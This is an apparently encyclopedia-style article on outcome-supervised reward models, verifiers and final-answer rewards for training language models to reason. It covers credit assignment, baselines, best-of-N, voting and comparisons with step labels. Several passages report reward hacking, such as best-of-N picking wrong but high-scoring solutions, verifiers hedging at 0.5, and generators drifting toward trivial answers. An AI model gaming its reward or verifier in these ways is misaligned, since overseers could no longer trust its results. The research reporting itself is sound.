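# Outcome-supervised reward models and final-answer rewards in training language models to reason

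## Final-answer rewards and the shortage of step labels

Outcome supervision trains a language model to reason by judging only its final answers. The model writes out a solution, a program or a second model checks the answer, and training makes solutions with answers judged correct more likely. Process supervision, the main alternative, judges each intermediate step. Since 2021 researchers have applied outcome supervision to school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and more recently to long tasks in which a model uses tools. It gives each solution a single number, however long the solution is, and this is the source of both its main attraction and its main difficulty.

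A small problem illustrates the difference. A farmer has 3 trays of 20 eggs. Twelve eggs break, and the farmer packs the rest in boxes of 6. How many boxes does the farmer fill? The table compares a sound four-step solution with a faulty one that takes "twelve eggs break" to mean twelve in each tray.

| Step | Sound solution | Faulty solution | Step label for the faulty solution |
|---|---|---|---|
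| 1 | 3 × 20 = 60 eggs | 3 × 20 = 60 eggs | correct |
| 2 | 60 − 12 = 48 left | 60 − 36 = 24 left | incorrect |
| 3 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 boxes | 24 ÷ 6 = 4 boxes | incorrect |
| 4 | Answer: 8 | Answer: 4 | incorrect |
| Outcome label | 1 | 0 | |

The faulty solution gets a single outcome label, 0, which shows only that it contains a mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that step labels also show where the mistake is, while both kinds of label carry the same information for a fully correct solution. The outcome label can also mislead, because a solution with two errors that cancel would still reach 8 and earn a 1.

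The last two step labels in the table follow a convention from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which counts steps before the first major mistake as correct and all steps from that mistake onward as incorrect. The arithmetic in dividing 24 by 6 is correct, though, so a reasonable person could label step 3 correct.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

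Reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, requires a task to be described in terms of states, actions and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the usual description for text. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or fragments of words) written so far. The action is the next token, which is appended to form the next state. The only randomness is in which token the model samples. The reward is zero at every token except the special one that ends the text, where it equals $R(x,y)$, the score of the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$. In the egg problem, $R$ is 1 if the answer is 8 and 0 otherwise.

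The policy $\pi$ is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. The value $V(s)$ of a partial solution $s$ is the average reward when the policy continues from $s$. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, $V(s)$ is the chance of finishing with the right answer.

Suppose the model solves the egg problem in 70% of its attempts (all numbers here are invented). The prompt alone then has a value of 0.7. A correct first step raises the value to 0.8. The misreading in step 2 cuts it to 0.1 rather than 0 because the model may still correct the mistake. Step 3 lowers it to 0.02, and the wrong final answer brings it to 0.

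The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the value of the state before it:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward once the policy has written token $a$ in state $s$. Because no reward arrives before the end, the advantage of each step here is just the change in value across it: +0.1, −0.7, −0.08 and −0.02. These sum to −0.7, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.7. The sum works out this way for every rollout, since the intermediate values cancel. The total credit to share out is therefore easy to calculate once the prompt's value is known. What the final reward leaves open is how to divide it.

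That division is the problem of credit assignment. For language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as deciding which tokens or groups of tokens contributed to the result. The problem gets harder as outputs get longer. Zhang puts a typical rollout at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that browse the web or repair software often pass 100,000. A reader can easily find the fatal step in the egg problem, but Zhang gives an average of 23,000 tokens for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on one competition, and a trace of that length still receives only a single bit of reward.

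### From one reward to an update for every token

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the expectation is over prompts and rollouts from the current policy. Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes one sampled token more probable at its position. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so the update raises the probability of every token in a rollout with reward 1, while a rollout with reward 0 contributes nothing.

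The tokens get equal weights because the reward is a property of the complete text. The probability of that text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the reward multiplies the whole sum. *ARCA* (2026) describes current practice as broadcasting one scalar uniformly over all the tokens of a rollout.

When a solution reaches the right answer by luck, a final-answer reward also reinforces its irrelevant and even mistaken parts. The method still works on average, because a token that has no effect on the answer appears in failures as well as successes, and its gains and losses cancel over many rollouts. But this requires a large number of rollouts. With few, the estimated gradient depends heavily on which attempts happened to succeed.

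The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a reference level for the reward, and to weight every token by $R - b$ instead of $R$. Rollouts that did better than the baseline become more likely and those that did worse become less likely. The subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, for a reason that takes one line. For a fixed prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

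because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, and a constant has no gradient. The proof needs $b$ to be independent of the sampled response. *ResT* (2025) gives a version for single tokens, in which the baseline may change along the text as long as it depends only on what came before the token in question. A learned estimate of the value can therefore act as a baseline at every position, an option that *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) presents as the finer-grained alternative to one number per rollout.

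In the egg problem, the baseline is the prompt's value of 0.7, so every token of the faulty rollout receives a weight of −0.7, including the tokens of its correct first step. But 80% of the rollouts that begin with this step end in the right answer, and in those the same tokens receive +0.3. Their average weight is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = +0.1, which is exactly the advantage of step 1. Uniform weighting therefore assigns the right credit in expectation, even though the credit is far off in most individual rollouts.

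The benefit of a baseline is easiest to see in a policy that makes a single choice between a right and a wrong option, with one parameter that sets the odds. If the policy picks the right option half the time, the raw reward gives an update of 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes the update 0.25 in both cases, which removes the noise without changing the mean.

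*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) states that the expected reward for the prompt is the baseline with the least variance, but this holds only approximately. If a policy picks the right option 90% of the time, the raw reward gives an update of 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure, while a baseline of 0.9 gives 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure. Both average 0.09, but the updates with the baseline are much noisier. The optimal baseline is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared size of its gradient, and it equals the expected reward only when that size is unrelated to success. In long texts the two are probably only weakly related, so the expected reward is a sensible default.

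Nobody knows the expected reward exactly, so training systems estimate it, often from other rollouts on the same problem. In the leave-one-out method, which Han and Hu describe, the baseline for each rollout is the mean reward of the others in its group. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success receives 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each failure −2/7, or about −0.29. Subtracting the mean of all eight instead gives +0.75 and −0.25. This breaks the independence condition, since each rollout's own reward enters its baseline, but Han and Hu show that the result differs only by the constant factor 7/8, which amounts to a slightly smaller learning rate.

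They also identify a case where the guarantee fails. Large training systems generate rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. A standard correction reweights each sample by the ratio of those probabilities, which engineers usually cap for stability. With the cap, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update, so the choice of baseline is no longer harmless.

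### A learned model, a checking program, and the place of the reward

The mathematics so far does not depend on where $R$ comes from. But the phrase "outcome reward" covers three things that vary independently, and conflating them causes a lot of confusion in the literature.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from solutions labelled by their final answers to estimate the probability that a new solution is right. It can make mistakes, like any neural network, but it needs no reference answer to score a solution to a new problem. An answer checker is a fixed program that compares an answer with a reference, runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof. For answers and code, it needs a reference or tests for every problem. The boundary is less clear in practice. To score two mathematics benchmarks, *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues,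 2026) first uses a rule-based checker, then a language model to decide whether the two answers are equivalent in cases the checker cannot resolve.

The third matter is timing. A reward is sparse if it arrives only once, at the end of the rollout, regardless of what produced it. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas in which an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, and a process reward is zero everywhere except at the ends of steps. A learned reward can be as sparse as a checked one, and the table of correspondences in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists both a correctness check and a learned model's score as examples of a reward that arrives only at the end.

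| Source of the score | What it measures | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | match with a reference, tests or proof rules | end of the text |
| Outcome reward model | estimated chance that the solution is right | end of the text |
| Preference reward model | which response people would prefer | end of the text |
| Process reward model | estimated correctness of each step | end of each step |

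These reward timings are customary but not required. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues makes a prediction after every step, although all its training labels come from final answers, so a developer could use its predictions as intermediate rewards.

Researchers also use "dense" and "sparse" inconsistently. Zhang calls the single score of a preference model "dense", apparently because it is graded instead of all-or-nothing, whereas Yang and colleagues would count it as sparse. Xi and colleagues likewise call the reward "denser" when they give a wrong but numeric answer a partial reward of 0.1 or 0.2, though it still arrives at the last token. Their full training reward also includes a small penalty at each token for drifting from the initial model, so it is not purely terminal. Below, "sparse" refers only to when the reward arrives.

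### Why step labels are scarce

Labels on every step locate the mistake in a solution, but they are expensive to collect. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, has whole-number answers that can be checked by exact string matching. Uesato and colleagues calculated that training on its final answers takes 1 to 4 tokens of human-supplied label per question, compared with hundreds for training on its written solutions.

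The gap between the supply of final-answer labels and step labels widens during training, because one reference answer can label any number of rollouts. Lightman and colleagues trained their large ORM on 100 sampled solutions per problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, without human labels. A step label applies to only one solution, so the old labels don't cover the new solutions that the policy generates as it changes.

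Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 step labels for their process reward model, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution. They had collected 1,085,590 labels before removing quality-control items and steps that the labelers could not judge. Experiments from 2022 onward examined how much step labels improve accuracy.

Labeling each step takes more time and money when the mathematics is harder. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded solutions that leading models wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes a step including reviews. For *MathDebugger* (2025), a project on errors in synthetic mathematical data, 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers worked for two months at a cost of about $50,000. Their work included finding the earliest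 error that invalidated each wrong answer.

Suitable annotators are hard to find even for easy problems. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on grade-school solutions and admitted 21, then discarded the labels of four who disagreed too often with the rest. For harder material, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. The annotators hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never received three matching verdicts.

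The first three annotators had all agreed on 66.7% of the flawed solutions kept from GSM8K, but on only 47.8% of those kept from Omni-MATH, the most difficult source. The problem extends to science and logic. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered both with three annotators per solution and two rounds in which they could answer each other's objections, and still discarded about 15% of the solutions.

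Annotators disagree more about where a solution went wrong than about whether it did. Fang and colleagues had two qualified mathematicians independently grade 180 model-written solutions to university-level problems, most of them proofs. The mathematicians agreed on whether to accept or reject a solution in 89.4% of cases. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time and came within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. One annotator may mark the line that states a false claim, while another marks the earlier line that made the claim seem to follow.

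Uesato and colleagues reported higher agreement, 92% on the first wrong step, but they used grade-school problems and had already removed the least consistent raters. On solutions with right answers, raters agreed 87% of the time about whether all the steps were sound. Most such solutions are sound, so two raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. One rater failed a solution because of a blank line before the answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

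Step labels would not be scarce if a program could check steps as easily as it checks answers. Lightman and colleagues saw "no simple way to automate process supervision", and Uesato and colleagues found no reliable programmatic check either. This is partly because a problem with one right answer can be solved correctly in many ways. A correct step may not appear in the reference solution, and a step that does appear there may be useless in a different argument. It is also unclear where one step ends and the next begins. Both Zheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions before labelling, because some models broke their text into fragments and others ran several inferences together. There is also no agreed way to label steps that follow from an earlier error, so both teams asked only for the first error. DeepSeek later named similar difficulties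 among its reasons for training R1 without step rewards.

Formal proofs are the exception, since a proof checker verifies every inference, but most reasoning traces are ordinary prose. Final answers are also convenient only when there is a short answer to compare, and 78.5% of the samples that Pandit and colleagues collected are open-ended. An informal proof has no entry in an answer key, so somebody has to read the steps.

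## 2021: Models trained to score whole solutions

A language model can write many attempts at a new problem, but without a reference answer, we need another way to choose among them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to select an attempt. Uesato and colleagues introduced the name "outcome-supervised reward model" a year later.

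The OpenAI team created GSM8K for this project and used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. These models wrote solutions from left to right and had no way to correct a mistake. Larger models did better, but a rough extrapolation suggested that fine-tuning alone would require a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, more than 50,000 times the size of the larger GPT-3 model. The researchers expected judging a solution to be easier than writing one.

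### The training procedure

The procedure has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the written solutions to the 7,500 training problems for 2 epochs, or two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one 1 or 0 by its final answer.
3. Train a verifier for one epoch to predict these labels.

For each test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one (best-of-N with N = 100). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this work and other methods of the period with three ideas that later training adopted: sampling many attempts, evaluating them with an outside signal, and making the successful ones more probable. The 2021 system used only the first two, since the verifier's scores never changed the generator.

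Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the generator after 2 epochs to keep its solutions varied. A verifier learns from the contrast between right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so it learns very little from a hundred near-copies of one solution. When they fine-tuned the 6B model for up to 100 epochs, its accuracy with a single attempt rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Repeated training on the same data made the model overconfident, so its attempts at a problem grew more alike.

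Writing out the steps improved accuracy even though nobody labelled them. A 6B model fine-tuned to give only the answer solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out its working first.

Let $v_\phi(x, y_{\le t})$ be the verifier's score after it has read the problem $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of the solution $y$. The training loss is the squared difference between the scores and the outcome label:

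$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(v_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x,y)\big)^2\right].$$

The label $R(x,y)$ is the same at every position, so each token of a solution that ends in the right answer has the target 1, including the tokens of any mistaken step. The loss excludes the tokens of the problem. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, made a negligible difference. Cross-entropy has since become standard, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives it as the canonical loss for an ORM, still with the outcome label copied onto every token.

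The verifier is a language model with a special token reserved in its vocabulary. Cobbe and colleagues used the model's raw score for that token, scaled and shifted by two learned numbers, as the prediction. The rest of the vocabulary remained free for ordinary text prediction. They trained the verifier on that too, repeating the written solutions often enough to make up half of the data. The added language-modelling loss improved the results. They reasoned that a model with a better grasp of how solutions are written can better tell good ones from bad. Starting the verifier from the generator's parameters instead of the original GPT-3 model also helped slightly, probably for the same reason.

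### One prediction at the end or one after every token

The loss above is for a token-level verifier. A solution-level verifier makes one prediction after reading the whole text, so only the term for $t = T$ remains. A prediction made partway through a solution still has a precise meaning, even though the answer that decides the label has not yet been written.

Take a partial solution $s$, and let $p$ be the chance that the generator, continuing from $s$, reaches the right answer. Across many continuations the label is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so a score $f$ has the expected squared error

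$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $f$, so the error is smallest when $f = p$. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point. The best possible prediction at a partial solution is therefore the generator's chance of finishing correctly, which is the value $V(s)$. In the egg problem, an ideal token-level verifier would give 0.8 after the correct first step and 0.1 after the misreading, without having seen a label for either step. Cobbe and colleagues described their verifier as a token-level value function. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved that, for a finite set of samples, the optimal score for a partial solution is the fraction of the samples passing through it that ended in the right answer. They used such scores to guide a search through partial solutions, a line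 of work that developed from 2023 onward.

The ideal score depends on the generator as well as the text. A mistaken step has a higher ideal score if the generator often corrects its own errors, so a verifier trained on one generator's samples can misjudge another's. In the training data, the opening words of a solution may recur in many of the 100 samples, but a long partial solution usually occurs only once, so the observed fraction is 0 or 1. The verifier can therefore approach the ideal score only by generalizing across similar texts.

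Once a solution is complete, the outcome no longer depends on chance, because the answer is visible and is either right or wrong. A perfect verifier would score every complete solution 0 or 1, so a score of 0.6 reflects only the actual verifier's uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

The token-level verifier learned more slowly than the solution-level verifier but ended up more accurate, and it was still improving when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. The researchers suspected that predicting at every token pushes a model to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing the right answer. This is plausible because the about 750,000 labelled solutions covered only 7,500 problems, so a verifier could reach a low training loss by memorizing each problem's answer and checking whether the solution ended with it. A memorized answer is much less useful for scoring the middle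 of a solution, before any answer has appeared.

When the researchers added dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to limit memorization, the solution-level verifier became about as accurate as the token-level one. Dropout helped the token-level verifier only slightly. Predicting at every token thus seems to have helped mainly by reducing overfitting, which other methods could also do.

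Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested newer ORMs for the same kind of memorization. They took solutions that contained an error but ended in the right answer, kept the last step, and replaced all the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. Performance fell markedly, and it fell more for verifiers with 7 billion parameters than for those with 1.5 billion. A verifier that merely recognized the answer would have performed as before, so these verifiers evidently use the intermediate text. This does not prove that they check the mathematics, because replacing the steps also made the solutions incoherent.

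### What verification gained on GSM8K

With the full training set, a 6B generator and a 6B verifier together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size, but that comparison doesn't account for computation. If the computation per token is proportional to model size, writing 100 solutions with a 6B model and scoring them with another takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one answer of the same length with the 175B model.

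With verification, the 175B model solved 55% of the test problems, based on the 45.0% error rate reported by Uesato and colleagues. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives 57% as the best earlier result from fine-tuning and 60% as the score for children aged 9 to 12. By August 2024, a verifier had raised accuracy on GSM8K to 93.4%.

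On small training sets, verification did no better than fine-tuning alone. The researchers again attributed this to memorization, reasoning that a verifier trained on few problems learns their answers faster than it learns to recognize sound reasoning. The 175B verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6B ones to overtake the fine-tuned baseline.

The team also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. This fits how best-of-N works, because a verifier can only pick from what the generator has written. The team also took this as a sign that verifiers often use fairly coarse cues to tell a generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking them thoroughly.

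Some of the published examples support this view. In one, the generator subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong piece of jewellery, and the verifier still scores the solution as correct. In another, by contrast, the verifier gives a low score to a solution whose reasoning is faulty but whose answer happens to be right. That low score is an error according to the outcome label, although a teacher would probably have agreed with it.

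The accuracy of the 6B system rose as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then declined. The researchers attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Suppose one sampled solution in 500 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one (an invented rate). Best-of-N returns such a solution whenever the batch contains one, which happens 18% of the time with 100 samples, 55% with 400, and almost always with 3,200. The decline is an early case of reward hacking, and it came from selection alone, without any training against the verifier. Ranking 100 candidates gave most of the benefit, and that number became the default.

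Letting several highly ranked solutions vote on the answer gives some protection against a single misleading solution, because the others can outvote it. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions when there were 100 samples, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200.

### Choosing an answer from scored solutions

There are several ways to choose one answer from the scores, and they can give different results. Suppose a model writes seven solutions to a problem and a verifier scores them as follows.

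| Answer | Scores | Number of solutions | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9, 0.2 | 2 | **0.9** | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.6, 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | **1.2** |
| 18 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | **3** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Best-of-N picks 12, the answer from the highest-scoring solution. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, ignores the scores and picks 18, the most common answer. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer and picks 15, which has the highest total. Cobbe and colleagues' vote among the three highest-scoring solutions, whose answers are 12, 15 and 15, would also give 15.

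The two solutions that answer 12 are either both right or both wrong, so the scores 0.9 and 0.2 cannot both be accurate. Best-of-N uses only the higher score, while weighted voting adds the two. Weighted voting also favors answers that more solutions reach, which helps when right solutions agree and wrong ones give different answers. The sums are not probabilities. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) divides each sum by the total to get numbers that add up to 1, here 0.42, 0.46 and 0.12. A single candidate would always get 1, however poor it is, so the method waits until there are enough candidates to compare.

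Weighted voting has usually been more accurate than best-of-N. Uesato and colleagues found that it lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues found a much larger difference on GSM8K with the OpenAI model code-davinci-002, where majority voting reached 80.0%, their verifier alone 65.9%, and weighted voting 82.3%. Their verifier was fairly small and trained on 1,000 problems, so its scores often overrode the answers of a generator that was better at the task. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, majority voting with the same generator reached only 43.8%, while the verifier reached 95.9% with or without votes. Votes deserve more weight when the generator is more reliable than the verifier.

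Later results on harder problems are similar. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) compared the three methods on the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. For a model that writes short solutions, weighted voting beat both alternatives with eight or more samples. Scores can help even with two samples, because majority voting cannot choose between two different answers. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a compressed 7B model scored 70.0% on 500 MATH problems with majority voting over two samples, 71.0% with a single answer generated without random sampling, and 72.7% with weighted voting over two samples.

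All forms of voting require a program to tell whether two answers match. Best-of-N does not, so it can also rank essays, programs or informal proofs.

### Verifiers that write out a check

The 2021 verifier has to score a solution in one pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) removed this limit by having the verifier answer in words. Its input is the problem and the solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as its next token.

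This change of format alone brought little. The direct version performed about as well as a conventional verifier, or slightly better. The larger gains came when the model first wrote out a step-by-step check and only then gave its verdict. Two checks of the same solution can differ, so Zhang and colleagues sampled $K = 32$ of them and averaged the results:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_i),$$

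where $c_i$ is the $i$-th written check.

In one example, a man replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and two other services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution treats $10 as the total for those two services, so it prices the pair at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that the man saves $42. The conventional verifier scored this wrong solution 0.999. The generative verifier identified the faulty step and gave an average score of 0.0015. It was less decisive on a wrong solution to a competition problem about the equation of a line, giving an average score of 0.438, compared with 0.827 from the conventional verifier.

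Training a verifier requires example checks, and having people write them would bring back the expense of step labels. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write checks for solutions to grade-school math problems and kept those whose verdict matched the outcome label. This filter is weak because a model that guesses passes it half the time. They therefore showed the model a reference solution while it wrote the checks, which made errors easier to find, and left the reference out of the verifier's training input. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the right answer. The trained verifier comments on every step, but it is still an outcome reward model because its only correctness labels come from final answers.

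The headline gains come from both sampling many solutions and checking them in writing. On the abstract algebra questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the generator alone scored 37.9%. Picking the best of 32 solutions raised the score to 50.0% with a conventional verifier and 53.5% with the generative verifier. On elementary mathematics, the generative verifier's advantage was only 0.5 points. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems, so written checks helped most on material far from the training data. On MATH, the generative verifier matched the conventional one's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

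Zhang and colleagues also used Cobbe and colleagues' mixture of tasks, training the verifier to write correct solutions as well as check them. This improved its checking, although too large a share of solution-writing made it worse. Training the model to check solutions also improved the ones it wrote.

### Outcome scorers in 2025 and 2026

Conventional scorers are still in use because they are fast. Lee and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per solution for a conventional ORM and 0.0571 seconds, more than a hundred times as long, for a generative one that wrote ten checks. But the generative ORM was the most reliable of the scorers they compared across 14 subject areas. The scorers included models that score each step, which researchers have compared with ORMs since 2022. When Lee and colleagues trained on one subject instead of all 14, the conventional ORM lost much of its accuracy, while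 the generative one lost little. The weakness that Cobbe and colleagues found on small datasets therefore seems to come mainly from the conventional design.

Lambert calls ORMs relatively niche, with limited support in open-source tools, and notes that the term is now used loosely. Some researchers keep the per-token design of 2021, while others apply the name to any model trained to predict whether a response is correct. Cobbe and colleagues' language-modelling loss is no longer a default part of the conventional design.

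A developer can also prompt an existing model to act as a judge without training it, though training can reduce the computation needed. A baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the model to act as a teacher, write a short check and give a true-or-false verdict, without solving the problem afresh. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared an 8B verifier prompted with two examples to the same model fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned version reached similar accuracy with up to 16 times less computation, because it needed fewer checks per solution.

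Some generative scorers are also given a reference answer, so they act as learned answer checkers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses such a model's confidence as a reward in subjects where answers vary too much for a fixed program to compare.

The newest scorers learn to check solutions through reinforcement learning, which removes the need for example checks. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) treats verification as a problem with a right answer. The model writes a long check of a solution, ends with a verdict of 1 or 0, and receives a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the outcome label and −1 if it does not. During training, accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and voting over 64 checks raised it to about 97.5%. However, the researchers chose the final model by its results on that exam. On the 2025 exam, which they did not use for this choice, accuracy with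 repeated checks levelled off at about 96%.

Shi and Jin removed every training problem for which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. With those problems included, a verifier can earn rewards by approving solutions to easy problems and rejecting solutions to hard ones. This doesn't help it choose among solutions to the same problem, and accuracy was lower when they left the problems in.

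They also proposed a selection rule with an adjustable balance between scores and votes. For $N$ solutions with $M$ checks each, it chooses the answer $a$ that maximizes

$$r(a) - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_a M + 1},$$

where $r(a)$ is the average verdict on solutions with that answer, $N_a$ is their number, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for answers with little evidence behind them. Suppose the scores in the table above are averages of ten checks each. With $\alpha = 1$, the answers 12, 15 and 18 come to 0.35, 0.40 and −0.04, so the rule picks 15. It switches to 18, the majority answer, only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 7.7. With this rule and 16 times the computation, the accuracy of an open 32B model on the 2025 AIME went from 54.2% to 70.0%.

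In late 2025 Lee and colleagues described reinforcement learning as an uncommon way to train verifiers, but several projects adopted it in 2026. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trains a judge on problems with text and images, which earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches a hidden label from a rule-based answer checker. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model learns to judge its own solutions.

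Training a model to verify solutions can also prepare it to learn to solve problems. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) trained one model directly on competitive programming and another on verification first. The directly trained model levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.33 when its solutions averaged 70,000 tokens, while the other reached about 0.38 at a similar length.

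Training one model to both generate and verify solutions addresses a problem with fixed verifiers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) warns that a verifier may overfit if it learns from the poor samples of a generator that never improves. But *V1* (2026) documents two ways that joint training can fail. In the first, the verifier learned to score every solution around 0.5, which is never badly wrong. The remedy was to reward only scores within 0.2 of the true label. Under that rule, when the verifier's estimate is that a solution has a 60% chance of being correct, it maximizes its expected reward by giving a score of 0.8 or more. The score therefore no longer estimates the probability of correctness, as it did under the squared-error loss of 2021.

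The other failure occurred when the verifier trained on pairs of wrong solutions. The generator could drift towards empty or obviously wrong answers, since these were easy to reject and earned the verifier high rewards. *V1* prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution.

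## 2022–2025: Comparing final-answer labels with step labels

Step labels cost far more than final-answer labels, so developers need to know whether they produce better models. Three major comparisons published between 2022 and 2025 reached different conclusions. On grade-school arithmetic, models trained on final answers got nearly as many answers right, but more of their correct answers came from faulty reasoning. On competition mathematics, step labels produced clearly better reward models. Across 14 subjects from law to engineering, step labels had no advantage. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who or what labelled the steps and how the researchers graded the results.

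### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first full comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They measured the final-answer error rate, which is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. They kept the two separate for safety reasons. A program can easily filter out wrong answers, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning passes the filter, and a student who reads it may learn the wrong method.

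The most outcome-based system used only five written solutions, as examples in its prompt. It learned by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model sampled 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right answer, trained on them as if a person had written them, and repeated this. The main process-based system instead learned by imitating the written solutions in GSM8K.

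Other systems used reward models. The ORM learned from the policy's own samples and their final answers. The PRM learned from human labels on 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Because this was so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters, so it had learned from final answers too. When trained against the ORM, the policy imitated the highest-scoring of 96 solutions; against the PRM, it built each solution one step at a time, taking the best of 96 candidates for each step.

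| What the policy learned from | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
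| Written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

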